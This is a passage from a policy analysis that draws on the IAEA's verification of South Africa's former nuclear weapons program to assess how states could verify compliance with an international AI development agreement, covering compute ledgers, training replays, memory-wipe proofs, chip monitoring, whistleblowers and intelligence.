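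2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is three times the limit on new training that Scher and colleagues propose. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ledger would have to account for more than 97 percent of the year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to rule out, because these chips could not complete one in a year even if they did nothing else.

The operator can cheat by exaggerating the declared work. If a job took a million chip-hours and the ledger records two million, the extra million is available for undeclared work. An electricity meter would confirm only that the chips were busy. The sensors that Baker and colleagues propose could expose this only if inspectors knew how much computation the declared jobs should have needed, and they list estimating that as an open problem. Ansari describes a tamper-proof companion processor that could count computation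 automatically and support claims that a chip had not performed certain operations. The processor needs more research before it could resist a determined government.

Cankaya doubts that totals like these reveal enough to detect covert development. That seems right for detailed rules about how developers use their models, but a total is more useful for checking a list of past training runs, since a large run cannot fit into a small number of chip-hours. The more serious limitation is that data centers had no trusted sensors before the agreement, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the past from the operator's own ledger. They would also miss training on undeclared chips or in a foreign data center. If Arvenia obtained a finished model from abroad, its own chip-hours would not show it.

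### Re-running parts of a declared run

Inspectors can test whether a ledger is padded by repeating some of the work it records. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots of the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. Inspectors pick two neighboring snapshots, load the earlier one, repeat the recorded steps, and check whether they arrive at the later one.

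Suppose Arvenia's declared run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP has 1,000 such intervals, and a fifth of them were fabricated to hide a secret run. If inspectors replay 20 intervals at random, they have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one false interval. The replays would take about three days on 1,000 H100s, or six months on 16. If only one interval were false, inspectors would have a 2 percent chance of finding it with 20 replays.

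An honest replay may not match exactly, because AI chips round numbers as they add them and can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Over many steps the differences can grow. The method in *OVIG* compares gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, and uses experiments to set a tolerance for harmless differences. Any tolerance leaves some room for careful cheating. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool a replay as an unsolved problem.

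Inspectors also need somewhere to do the replaying. Arvenia will not send its weights to a foreign computer, and the inspectors will not trust one that Arvenia controls. The usual proposal is a cluster that both sides have checked, but Scher and Thiergart say such a cluster would be hard to achieve. Training across several data centers poses another problem. A reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, calls this a tricky edge case because the links between the centers carry so much data and are hard to secure.

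Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the shared cluster by letting a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the weights or data. *OVIG* describes current versions as requiring too much computation for routine use in training large models. The proofs are improving faster for running models than for training them, and according to the AViD account, real-time proofs for running frontier models will likely become increasingly plausible in the coming years.

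Some newer methods collect the evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a website to which developers can stream a training run for verification. The site checks the training and looks up hashes of the training data in a central collection of known texts, so visitors can see how much of the data matches. It can also list runs that nobody has verified, which visitors have to take on trust. Nearly every model in an initial AI declaration would start out unverified, because its developer trained it before such evidence was required.

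All these checks concern runs that the developer declared. If inspectors replay Arvenia's run and everything matches, they know that the declared training produced the declared model. They learn about other models only indirectly, by confirming that this run used the chip-hours recorded for it in the ledger.

### How long developers keep training logs

A replay is possible only if the snapshots still exist. If Arvenia's model takes up a terabyte, 1,000 snapshots of the weights take up a petabyte, which would fill 1,000 of the drives mentioned earlier. Restarting training exactly also requires the running averages that the training program uses to adjust each parameter, and these can take up more space than the weights. Developers save snapshots mainly to recover from crashes, so they have little reason to keep most of them after a run succeeds. The smaller records, such as the settings, the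 order of the data and the curve of the model's errors, take up very little space, but they are much easier to fake than snapshots.

Current laws do little to preserve snapshots. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for six months, but Verik's *The Verification Gap at Machine Speed* notes that the Act does not require independent verification of them. Those logs record what a system did in use. For general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to document the training process and the computation used, and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks them to keep old versions of this documentation for ten years. An inspector in 2035 could therefore read that a model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but have no snapshots with which to test the figure.

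According to Verik, the United States is in roughly the same position. Its standards agency, NIST, began an initiative in February 2026 that covers auditing AI agents, but the standards were still in draft.

Keeping logs for six months would be too short even if the rule did cover training. Arvenia trained its model last autumn and has until 1 May to submit its declaration. If the run ended in November and the inspectors arrived in June, the company could lawfully have deleted the logs by then. Even the IAEA's five-year minimum for keeping records would have been too short for the Y Plant.

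Governments could order developers to preserve their logs as soon as negotiations begin, much as courts order companies to preserve documents before a trial. Under Cankaya's proposal, the developer would keep the readable records, an outside body would hold their hashes, and inspectors would later request a random selection. A developer that had deleted a requested record could not produce a file that matched the hash. It might blame a failed disk, and inspectors could not tell from the hash whether that was true. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how much more the developer must disclose after each unexplained mismatch.

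### Proving that a machine is empty

A developer that agrees to give up a model can delete it in front of inspectors, but the developer controls the software that reports the deletion. An erasure proof does not rely on that software. The inspector has the machine fill all its memory with particular numbers, then asks for the numbers at random locations. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for a model.

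The engineering firm Amodo has tested this on a server with Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* explains that sending in enough numbers to fill a rack would take two to three hours, so the machine calculates them from a short starting value instead. A cheater could then leave part of the memory unfilled and calculate each number when asked. To prevent this, Amodo allows one millisecond for a reply. The processor could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, so Amodo designed the sequence to make recalculating any requested number take at least 65,536 steps.

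From these results, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray in a newer Nvidia system would take 43 minutes. Wiping 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than a day, because the firm's test drive soon slowed to far below its advertised speed. Inspectors also have to wipe every device at the same time, or the operator could move the model from one to the next. Even network switches have some memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe them.

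A small part of each machine's memory has to stay unwiped because it holds the operating system and drivers. Amodo expects to get this below one gibibyte, about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. But 1,000 machines with that much unwiped memory could together hold the whole model. An operator would have trouble hiding the model there without crashing the machines, though inspectors of a large cluster would still want to rule it out.

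A successful wipe proves that one machine no longer contains the model. This would be useful when an owner hands in chips or moves them to a monitored building, and it could clear out hidden programs between jobs. But it can't rule out a copy on a drive in somebody's desk. Inspectors who watched South Africa's papers burn couldn't rule out other copies either, although they could see that those papers were gone.

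### The chips needed to run a hidden model

A copied model does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips, so the remaining option is to monitor the chips and check that they run only declared models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. Cankaya would use similar devices on the network cables. Inspectors would later select some of the recorded work and have it repeated in a secure room. If the results differed, the cluster might have been running another model.

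Cankaya argues that inspectors do not have to catch everything. A government that wants to stay in the agreement while breaking it has to avoid detection every time, so even a modest chance of being caught adds up. A 1 percent chance of detection on any given day becomes a 97 percent chance within a year. The calculation assumes that the hidden model is running on chips that inspectors monitor.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts groups of up to 16 H100s, which together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Training a model at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on these chips would take two to five years, depending on arithmetic precision, but they could load a stolen one in minutes.

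They could also do a lot of work with it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 H100s could therefore produce up to 3,200 tokens a second. In practice they would be slower, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Even a tenth of that speed would produce a long novel about every ten minutes. That is too slow to serve a country's population, but fast enough for a small team looking for weaknesses in software, for example. A limit set to prevent secret training is therefore much too high to prevent secret use.

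A larger model would need more chips, though the owner could shrink it by storing each parameter in fewer bytes. A model with three trillion parameters needs 75 H100s at two bytes per parameter and 19 at half a byte, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

The monitoring equipment is at an early stage. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot with network devices on a single rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is installing its own equipment on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, which will try to defeat the equipment and publish the results, including any failures.

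Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* allows 18 months for the project. It reports that nobody has begun serious attacks on systems that check a model's work by repeating it, and that scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved. The company says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". The equipment also cannot detect what happens on undeclared chips.

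## Testimony, intelligence and the state's willingness to cooperate

No scanner can find a model on a drive in a desk, but the person who put it there knows about it. Similarly, hundreds of South Africans knew things about the weapons program that inspectors could not learn from ingots or plant logbooks. The program was top secret until March 1993, so none of them were free to discuss it with the inspectors before then.

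### Why South Africa kept silent in 1991

Stumpf, who chaired the dismantling committee, defends the government's silence about the program on legal grounds. He argues that the NPT's obligations begin only at accession, and that the IAEA's General Conference had asked about nuclear material and facilities, not about projects that had already ended. Both are fair readings of the texts. He adds that the government carefully considered announcing the program when it joined the treaty and decided against it.

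*South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), gives his reasons. The government feared that an announcement would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and political strife at home made the program hard to acknowledge. Both reasons are believable for the second half of 1991.

Some officials hoped to keep the program secret permanently. When Armscor cleaned up the Circle, its bomb factory, workers took out walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium section. An Armscor official told ISIS that they wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny that the program had existed, and several of them did not believe anyone would ever reveal it. This is hard to reconcile with Stumpf's description of a policy of full transparency after accession, and for twenty months that policy did not cover the weapons.

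The amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that South Africa declared made its weapons program difficult to hide. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos says that if de Klerk had not disclosed the program, the IAEA would have had to raise it, because nobody makes that much HEU just to fuel the SAFARI-1 research reactor. South Africa had declared several times the roughly 100 kg of weapon-grade fuel that the United States had once supplied for the reactor. Because that fuel was also highly enriched, high enrichment alone would have proved little.

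Stumpf and Perricos can both be right, because South Africa had no duty to explain the stock and inspectors were entitled to draw conclusions from its size. The inspectors kept those conclusions to themselves because the IAEA's rules protect information that states give it and South Africa insisted on strict confidentiality.

The press soon learned of the stock anyway. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), then the main opposition movement, said the government might have hidden weapon-grade uranium from the inspectors. De Klerk acknowledged in his March 1993 speech that such accusations were turning into a campaign, so outside pressure contributed to the disclosure.

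Doubts remained after his speech. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* quoted an estimate by Gary Milhollin, an American weapons expert, that six bombs would have needed 150 kg of enriched uranium, leaving 250 kg of his 400 kg total unexplained. That is 25 kg per bomb, but South Africa's crude design used about 55 kg, so seven cores would account for 385 kg. Outsiders could not correct the estimate until South Africa revealed how much uranium its design needed.

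### What American intelligence suspected

American analysts doubted that South Africa would declare everything. The day after accession, they wrote in the CIA's daily intelligence report (*South Africa*, 11 July 1991) that the government had probably not decided whether to declare all its HEU. They expected it to hold back uranium already made into weapon parts, and thought it might keep a stock of those parts. In fact, the melted cores had been going back to the AEC since March, and South Africa declared them that autumn. The analysts also noted that the government had 18 months to let inspections begin, but it signed its safeguards agreement in less than ten weeks.

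An earlier CIA paper, *South Africa*, had warned that South African membership could damage the treaty's credibility by making it seem to tolerate a de facto nuclear weapon state. That may explain why the analysts were so suspicious of a declaration they had wanted for years.

*U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (2006), a collection of documents from the National Security Archive, shows a long argument inside the US government. The CIA director's Nonproliferation Center suspected that South Africa had understated its production, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inconclusive. In March 1992 the bureau noted reports that South Africa had kept poor operating records. This was true of the measurements of depleted uranium, but not of the Y Plant's daily logs. That August the bureau added a dissenting footnote to a draft paper from the Center,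 and in September it complained that the Center had cut parts of the footnote.

By December 1992 the bureau was considering where any undeclared HEU might be. It judged an underground store very unlikely and a transfer to another country less unlikely. In February 1993 the CIA's new director, James Woolsey, made the doubts public, saying "we have some concerns about the accuracy of South Africa's declaration". The IAEA had by then carried out about 80 inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

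Nobody found any missing uranium. The National Security Archive reported in 2006 that no evidence of deception had emerged since majority rule began. This lack of evidence is more informative because the ANC, which had accused the old government of hiding uranium, controlled that government's surviving files after 1994. However, officials had shredded most of the weapons program's papers by then.

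The analysts had little intelligence on the program. In 1983 the CIA received new information, almost certainly from a human source, but it was mostly about the program's past. The agency had no direct intelligence on how the weapons had developed after August 1977. ISIS calls the Circle, the bomb factory, essentially invisible to foreign intelligence. Western governments could therefore tell the IAEA about old sites such as Building 5000, the disused laboratory at Pelindaba, but not about the Circle. Before the 1993 visits an American expert briefed the team on what the United States knew, but Kelley, who was on the team, says the briefing was only somewhat more detailed than published sources. Suspecting that some HEU was missing did not help inspectors much, because they still did not know where to look for it.

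### The standing invitation

South Africa invited the IAEA to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", in Stumpf's words. Perricos recalls a letter that also promised access to any person. The version Kelley quotes is narrower, promising full access to places connected with the former weapons program and case-by-case access to other places. Under that wording, the South Africans could refuse to show the team the fiber-winding shop at Somchem without formally breaking their promise.

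In practice, the inspectors usually got where they wanted to go quickly. Perricos says they followed up every hint by the fastest means available. But on the way to the Vastrap test site, the Air Force had the wrong coordinates and had to fly around looking for it.

Without an invitation, the IAEA would have had to use its formal right to demand a special inspection, which can go beyond the places a state has declared. Kelley knows of only two such demands, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the agency has in effect lost the right by not using it. An invited visit is easier for both sides because the state can call it voluntary, but the state can also end it at any time.

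South African officials' later accounts show that testimony is more useful to inspectors when they can check it against records. De Klerk said the program became a military deterrent in 1974, Stumpf says 1977, and Armscor says 1978. All the officials who spoke to ISIS insisted that the government never meant to use the bombs, but Roger Jardine of the ANC did not believe them. Inspectors could not have resolved disagreements about motives, and did not need to. They could do more with an AEC official's statement that Building 5000 never held HEU again after its first test, because they could compare it with records of where the HEU had been.

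Perricos also says that the more transparent a state is, the more inspectors can accept certain things. This is reasonable if he means that a state which answers every new question deserves some patience over a gap in old records. But the remark should worry an auditor, because a government with something to hide can also be welcoming. Inspectors should give a state credit for records they can test and buildings they can visit, and very little for its friendliness.

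South Africa was also not open about all its weapons programs, so its cooperation on uranium was no guide to its honesty in other fields. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, notes that international inspectors verified the end of only the nuclear program. The country had also developed biological weapons in the 1980s, violating a treaty it ratified in 1975.

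### The two closed subjects

Before the 1993 visits, South Africa and the IAEA agreed that inspectors would not investigate the program's foreign sources of equipment, materials, documents, computer codes and expertise, or ask about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs.

Kelley explains why the team's questions about purchases and delivery systems were limited. South Africa had been under sanctions, so details of its purchases could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in the country. Questions about delivery systems could have exposed ordinary military capabilities soon after the war in Angola. Both limits seemed reasonable at the time, and Kelley thinks neither prevented the team from reaching its conclusions. The United States separately oversaw the destruction of many of South Africa's missile capabilities, because no international agency inspects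 missiles.

The limit on suppliers had drawbacks. According to ISIS, the program had imported machine tools, furnaces, valves and instruments in violation of sanctions, and South Africa had bought low-enriched uranium from China without safeguards. The IAEA found no sign that South Africa had fed this uranium into the Y Plant, but the supplier's papers stayed confidential. The limit also protected the companies that had broken the sanctions, some of which may have had other customers.

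In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors seized tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures and purchase orders. The documents exposed the trafficking routes, and governments used them to tighten export controls. Inspectors also knew the serial numbers of manufacturing machines that suppliers had delivered to Iraq, so they could look for each one. The agreement with South Africa ruled out this way of testing whether a declaration was complete.

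### An amnesty for smuggled chips

A state that obtained AI chips in breach of export controls would want the same promise about suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought hundreds of thousands of such chips into China alone by the end of 2025. A state could not declare these chips properly without exposing whoever sold them, because the manufacturer can trace a serial number to the first buyer. Without some protection for its suppliers, the state might leave the chips off its list.

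Suppose Morland, the invented country with about a million chips, admits to having 20,000 smuggled ones. If inspectors agree not to ask about suppliers, they can confirm only that those 20,000 exist. If they are allowed to trace the serial numbers to a server company abroad, they might learn that it diverted 30,000 chips to Morland, and could then ask where the other 10,000 are.

An agreement to ignore suppliers' records would weaken verification of an AI program more than it did in South Africa. The Y Plant made all of South Africa's HEU, so inspectors could check production without knowing who sold the country its valves. But if a country imports its chips, the suppliers' records are the production records, and ignoring them would remove the best test of whether its declaration is complete.

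A better bargain would protect the people involved and still let inspectors use the evidence. Inspectors could trace the chips in confidence, while exporting governments promised not to prosecute anyone on the basis of what inspectors learned. The promise should cover only chips bought before negotiations began, or dealers would hurry to sell more before the deadline. It should also cover only chips that the state declares on time, to discourage it from hiding any.

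This would be hard to arrange. The United States would have to give up some criminal cases, and many Americans would say it was rewarding smugglers. Morland would also have to trust that American inspectors were not passing names to American prosecutors. If it did not, inspectors could still count the chips without tracing them, which is better than leaving them in an undeclared warehouse.

Military secrecy is easier to accommodate, because a state could refuse to discuss what its armed forces do with AI and still declare the chips and models they have.

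### North Korea, Iraq and Libya

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the country declared a small amount of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to see two sites that it believed held waste from this work, and North Korea refused. When the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Under a deal with the United States in 1994, it froze its plants and let inspectors verify the freeze. Perricos remembers them working in unheated buildings at 30 below zero, with no help from their hosts. The inspectors could confirm that the plants were idle, but they never established how much plutonium North Korea had already made,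 and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

Iraq's first declaration after the 1991 war was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. The inspectors needed the right the UN Security Council had given them to go anywhere and question anyone. In September 1991 a team raided two office buildings before dawn. Iraqi officials took back the documents from the first building and, after the second raid, held the team in a parking lot for several days. The inspectors still obtained two progress reports on the weapons program, which guided their work for years. More papers came in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run the program, defected to Jordan. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. By early 2003 the inspectors could document that Iraq had not revived the program, but the United States and its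 allies invaded anyway.

Libya gave up its nuclear program in December 2003, two months after Britain and others seized centrifuge parts being shipped there. It then handed over bomb drawings that Western intelligence had not known about. Two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, spent about 30 person-days in the country and visited some 20 facilities. No government had briefed them on where to look, and everything Libya showed them was within about 100 km of Tripoli. They found no sign that it was hiding anything, though officials withheld financial papers, apparently to conceal corruption. The United States removed the centrifuge equipment, and by 2018 the IAEA had concluded that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material. But Libya had stopped cooperating as soon as it got what it wanted, an end to sanctions and a return to the oil market.

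The gap in South Africa's uranium balance may have been large enough for two of its bombs, but South Africa responded with more records and more visits, which narrowed the gap. North Korea refused further access when inspectors found a discrepancy there. The size of the discrepancy does not explain why the two cases ended differently. Inspectors can work without a state's cooperation, as they did in Iraq, but only with powers like those the Security Council imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

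Cooperation only partly explains why verification succeeded in South Africa and Libya. Both states had already decided to give up their programs, so they had little to lose by being open, whereas North Korea had made no such decision. South Africa and Libya cooperated partly because they had little left to hide. A state joining an AI agreement could imitate that cooperation by being very open about the sites it had declared, so inspectors would learn more from how it responded to a request it had not expected. Libya's case is also a reason to hold back some of the rewards until inspectors have finished.

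### How many people know

Baker's team at RAND counts whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of its six layers of verification. These three need no new technology, so governments could start using them while engineers are still developing chip security and sensors. They can also uncover any kind of violation, including a hidden copy of a model. But they work only if enough people know about the violation and at least one of them reveals it.

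Developing a large AI model has usually involved hundreds of people. The table compares the number of contributors Baker and colleagues counted for three models with the size of the workforce at the Circle. The last column gives the chance of at least one report if each person independently has a 0.2 percent chance of making one, which is only an illustrative figure.

| Project | People | Most closely involved | Chance of a report |
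|---|---|---|---|
| The Circle, early 1980s | 100 | 40 | 18% |
| The Circle, 1989 | 300 | about 150 | 45% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 85 | 44% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 222 | 65% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 712 | 92% |

The lists of contributors leave out many people who would know about an undeclared data center, such as electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants. But a government can restrict who knows. Only about 20 people built the bombs at the Circle in its early years, and with 20 people the chance of a report falls to 4 percent.

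People also don't decide independently whether to report a secret program. Armscor hired only native-born South Africans with no other citizenship for the Circle, and all of them needed top secret clearance. A government could choose the staff of a secret AI project in the same way. No one has shown that anyone at the Circle told foreign governments where it was. But the staff had no safe way to report it and nobody was offering a reward, so the case is weak evidence of how well a proper whistleblower program would have worked.

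Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI would take over more of the work and leave fewer people who could report a violation. That shift is now well under way. They suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential witness. Even a highly automated project would need managers, and people to build and maintain the data center.

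A small research team is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centers and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that AI research needs relatively few chips. It suggests checking financial records for chip rentals and hiring. Researchers who keep working despite a ban might also leave public clues.

### Protecting informants

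A hotline is not enough if the government can watch its citizens' computers and offices. Baker and colleagues propose an agreement that would require companies to send relevant employees regularly to a building the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. At companies like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, only those most likely to have relevant information would go.

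Many employees would not know whether their employer's declaration was accurate, because they would never have seen it. Baker and colleagues propose letting them read the relevant parts on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither side can see. An engineer could then notice, for example, that the declaration leaves out a training run she worked on.

Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among the methods that need no consent from the country under suspicion. This is true of someone who flees abroad with documents, but a government could forbid the regular visits that would protect people who stay.

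Rewards might encourage insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and in 2018 it awarded $83 million to three people who had reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that someone can independently confirm, to discourage false ones. Scher and colleagues caution that a foreign reward may look like paying citizens to defect, and they think some insiders would come forward because they were afraid of what they were building.

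In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to people who expose a state's secrets. Hussein Kamel's case shows why they may need it. He returned to Baghdad in February 1996 and was dead within days. When UN inspectors interviewed him in Jordan before his return, they brought a contract interpreter, and Kamel told them to get the man out of the room, saying, "He works for me!" An inspecting body would therefore need to vet its own staff before asking anyone to trust it.

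### Interviews with staff

Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody wants to report one. Inspectors ask several people the same factual questions separately and compare the answers with each other and with the declaration.

Inspectors could use engineers' testimony to settle the open question about Arvenia, the small invented country. Its AI company had rented chips for 90 days, and it is unclear whether it used slower 16-bit arithmetic for the declared training run or also trained a second model. The declared run would have taken about 75 days with the slower arithmetic and about 38 with the faster kind. If three engineers separately remember a run of five or six weeks, inspectors should ask what the chips were used for during the rest of the rental.

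Interviewees can agree on a story beforehand, but it is harder to agree on answers to every small question, such as who was on call when a training run crashed. The company might also send people who know nothing about the work. Baker and colleagues propose checking whether each person has the knowledge the job requires and whether their publications and social media fit the role. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask.

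Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the places they inspect. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees for the interviewees' safety, and believe governments could set this up within a year. Lie detectors would add little. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the CIA requires polygraph tests of all its personnel, but scientists have not established that the tests screen people reliably. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

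### What intelligence agencies can add

National intelligence is the only one of the three methods that a state cannot stop by refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than finding them itself. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to governments, since an international agency that spied would create new risks for its members. Smaller countries would then have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

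Governments also have to be willing to share what they find. Scher and colleagues propose that their inspecting body include a division to receive intelligence from all parties, and say that every party must be able to trust that division. In Iraq, the United States disguised its sources before sharing information, which protected them but made it harder for inspectors to judge a tip for themselves. It also gave inspectors maps with its own building numbers. The Iraqis used those numbers in their answers, then refused to say how they matched the numbers in Iraq's own documents.

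Bad tips waste time. Kelley describes French military divers searching the Tigris for the water intakes of a reactor supposedly hidden under a housing complex, and finding nothing. In 2002 governments were still sending the UN suspicions about Iraq that inspectors had dealt with a decade earlier. A tip about a secret data center would be easier to check if it included an address, because the building would need power and cooling.

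### When the developer is a private company

South Africa's government owned both the AEC and Armscor, so de Klerk could order them to dismantle the bombs and later to admit inspectors. Even so, officials escorting the inspectors in 1993 were surprised to learn about uncontrolled work with depleted uranium at Somchem. A government has less control over a private AI company and may know less about it. The company could hide a model or a stock of chips from the government, and the government would then sign a false declaration in good faith.

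A government that promised inspectors access to anyone, anywhere would need the legal power to make the company comply. It would need a law that let inspectors enter private offices and data centers and that protected employees who talked to them from dismissal or lawsuits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses international search warrants for property, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve each warrant. Some of the company's records and staff might be abroad, where inspectors would need another government's permission.

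Companies have their own reasons to keep employees quiet. Baker and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company suppressed whistleblowers, and a company facing heavy penalties for an undeclared model would have more reason to do so. Its government might help, especially if it regarded the model as a national asset.

A private company's staff are also harder to keep silent than the Circle's were. They can resign and join a competitor, and the company cannot hire only native-born citizens without losing many of the people it wants. If the government and the company each fear being blamed for a false declaration, either may talk to the inspectors first. Inspectors should therefore interview government officials and company staff separately, and ask both for the same records.

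## How the verdict was reached and how long it stays valid

The General Conference asked the IAEA to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. The agency never wrote outright that it was. It gave verdicts in 1992 and 1993 and a third for 2010, wording each to fit the evidence it had.

### "No evidence" in September 1992

The IAEA ended its first report by saying that its team had found "no evidence" that either the list of facilities or the inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. These findings describe only what the team found, so they would still be true if South Africa had hidden an ingot where nobody looked. The agency added that it would ask for access to more places if new information pointed to them.

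The IAEA's finding about material was generous. In the same report, it recorded apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants. Poor measurements may explain these discrepancies, but they are still some evidence. The IAEA left them out of its conclusions, where it called the inventory consistent with the historical records, given the "inherent difficulties" of evaluating fifteen years of data.

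### "Reasonable to conclude" in September 1993

By its second report, the IAEA had sent 22 inspection missions to South Africa, about one a month since November 1991, and had carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites. In August 1992 inspectors checked the stocks at different plants at nearly the same time, which makes it hard for a state to present the same material twice. Kelley estimates that the work on the uranium figures took hundreds of person-days, and the investigation of the weapons themselves about 30.

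The agency now found it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium leaving the Y Plant was consistent with the uranium fed into it, and that the plant's capacity was consistent with the HEU South Africa had declared. This is a stronger claim than "no evidence" because it is a positive inference that a critic could challenge with better records or a corrected calculation. The agency's position had changed because of the review that shrank the Y Plant's discrepancy and the reconstruction of what the plant could have made.

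The IAEA's wording within the 1993 report also varied with the quality of the records.

| Subject | Verdict in September 1993 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HEU supplied to Armscor | All of it had returned to the AEC | Records of transfers in both directions |
| HEU made by the Y Plant | "Reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount fits the plant's capacity | Operating records and technical reports |
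| Natural and depleted uranium in the weapons program | "No indication" that substantial amounts are missing | Records of what came back, but none of what went in |
| Sensitive weapon parts | "No indication" that any remain usable | Surviving parts, logbooks and brief dismantling lists |
| Undeclared facilities | No information suggesting that any exist | Site visits and outside information |

The agency had made nearly the same statement in 1992, when it did not know about the Circle, so a statement of this kind is weak evidence that no undeclared facilities exist.

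Later summaries state the verdict more strongly than the original did. In a timeline, Kelley calls the outcome "a completeness report confirming South African declarations". But in September 1993 the Z Plant's discrepancy was still unexplained, and the IAEA had yet to finish the detailed inspection arrangements for eight facilities.

### Doubts in Washington and in Africa

The day before President George H. W. Bush left office in January 1993, the White House sent Congress a report on nuclear programs around the world. The Los Angeles Times quoted the report's finding that the United States had "serious questions about South Africa's compliance" with its treaty obligations. Questioning compliance went further than the concern about accuracy that the CIA director raised a few weeks later, because an inaccurate declaration may be an honest mistake. State Department officials were milder, saying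 that South Africa was working with the IAEA to clear up the discrepancies and that verification "is inherently complicated and takes time".

The White House apparently saw the discrepancies as a possible breach of the treaty, while the IAEA thought they might be bad bookkeeping. In January 1993 nobody outside South Africa could be sure which was right. One anonymous American official made a weaker complaint, that South Africa had refused to tell the IAEA how enriched its uranium was, beyond giving a range. But the IAEA had reported the previous September that inspectors had verified the declared amounts of uranium-235, which they could hardly have done without knowing the enrichment.

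South Africa had asked the United States to buy its weapon-grade uranium, and American officials were considering a plan to dilute it and sell it back as reactor fuel. They hesitated because they were not sure South Africa had told them about all of it.

African governments applied pressure through the United Nations and the IAEA. Two months after the IAEA's General Conference adopted Zaire's resolution in 1991, the UN General Assembly made a similar request. In 1992 the General Conference took note of the "no evidence" report but asked South Africa to keep cooperating. It told the Director General to report again a year later, under an agenda item called "The Denuclearization of Africa", and asked him to help African states set up a zone free of nuclear weapons. Experts from the UN and the Organization of African Unity were already working on a treaty for the zone, and wanted every member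 to declare its nuclear program and accept inspection. They met in Harare less than two weeks after de Klerk's speech, but ran out of time to finish their draft. South Africa ratified the eventual treaty in 1998.

The demand for a second report was useful because, without it, the public record might have ended with "no evidence" and two unexplained discrepancies. Accusations of cheating were riskier. South Africa was giving inspectors more than the treaty required, and a government that is accused of a breach after opening its old records may decide to offer only the minimum.

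Doubts can also last longer than the reasons for them. Kelley writes that as late as 2003 the United States was pressing inspectors in Iraq to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues". The issues were minor and unlikely ever to be resolved, so they could justify endless inspections. He warns that the best way for a party to keep its nuclear weapons is to undermine confidence in inspectors. An opponent could have used South Africa's unresolved issues in this way, since work on some of its HEU waste lasted until 2012, but the IAEA reached its verdict without waiting for them to be settled.

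Specialists still discuss how much assurance the verdict gives. In June 2021 VERTIC, a London-based organization that studies treaty verification, and the University of the Witwatersrand held a workshop on the South African case with the theme "sufficient assurance?". VERTIC (2021) described the case as the only practical attempt to verify how much fissile material an enrichment program had produced outside international safeguards.

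### The broader conclusion

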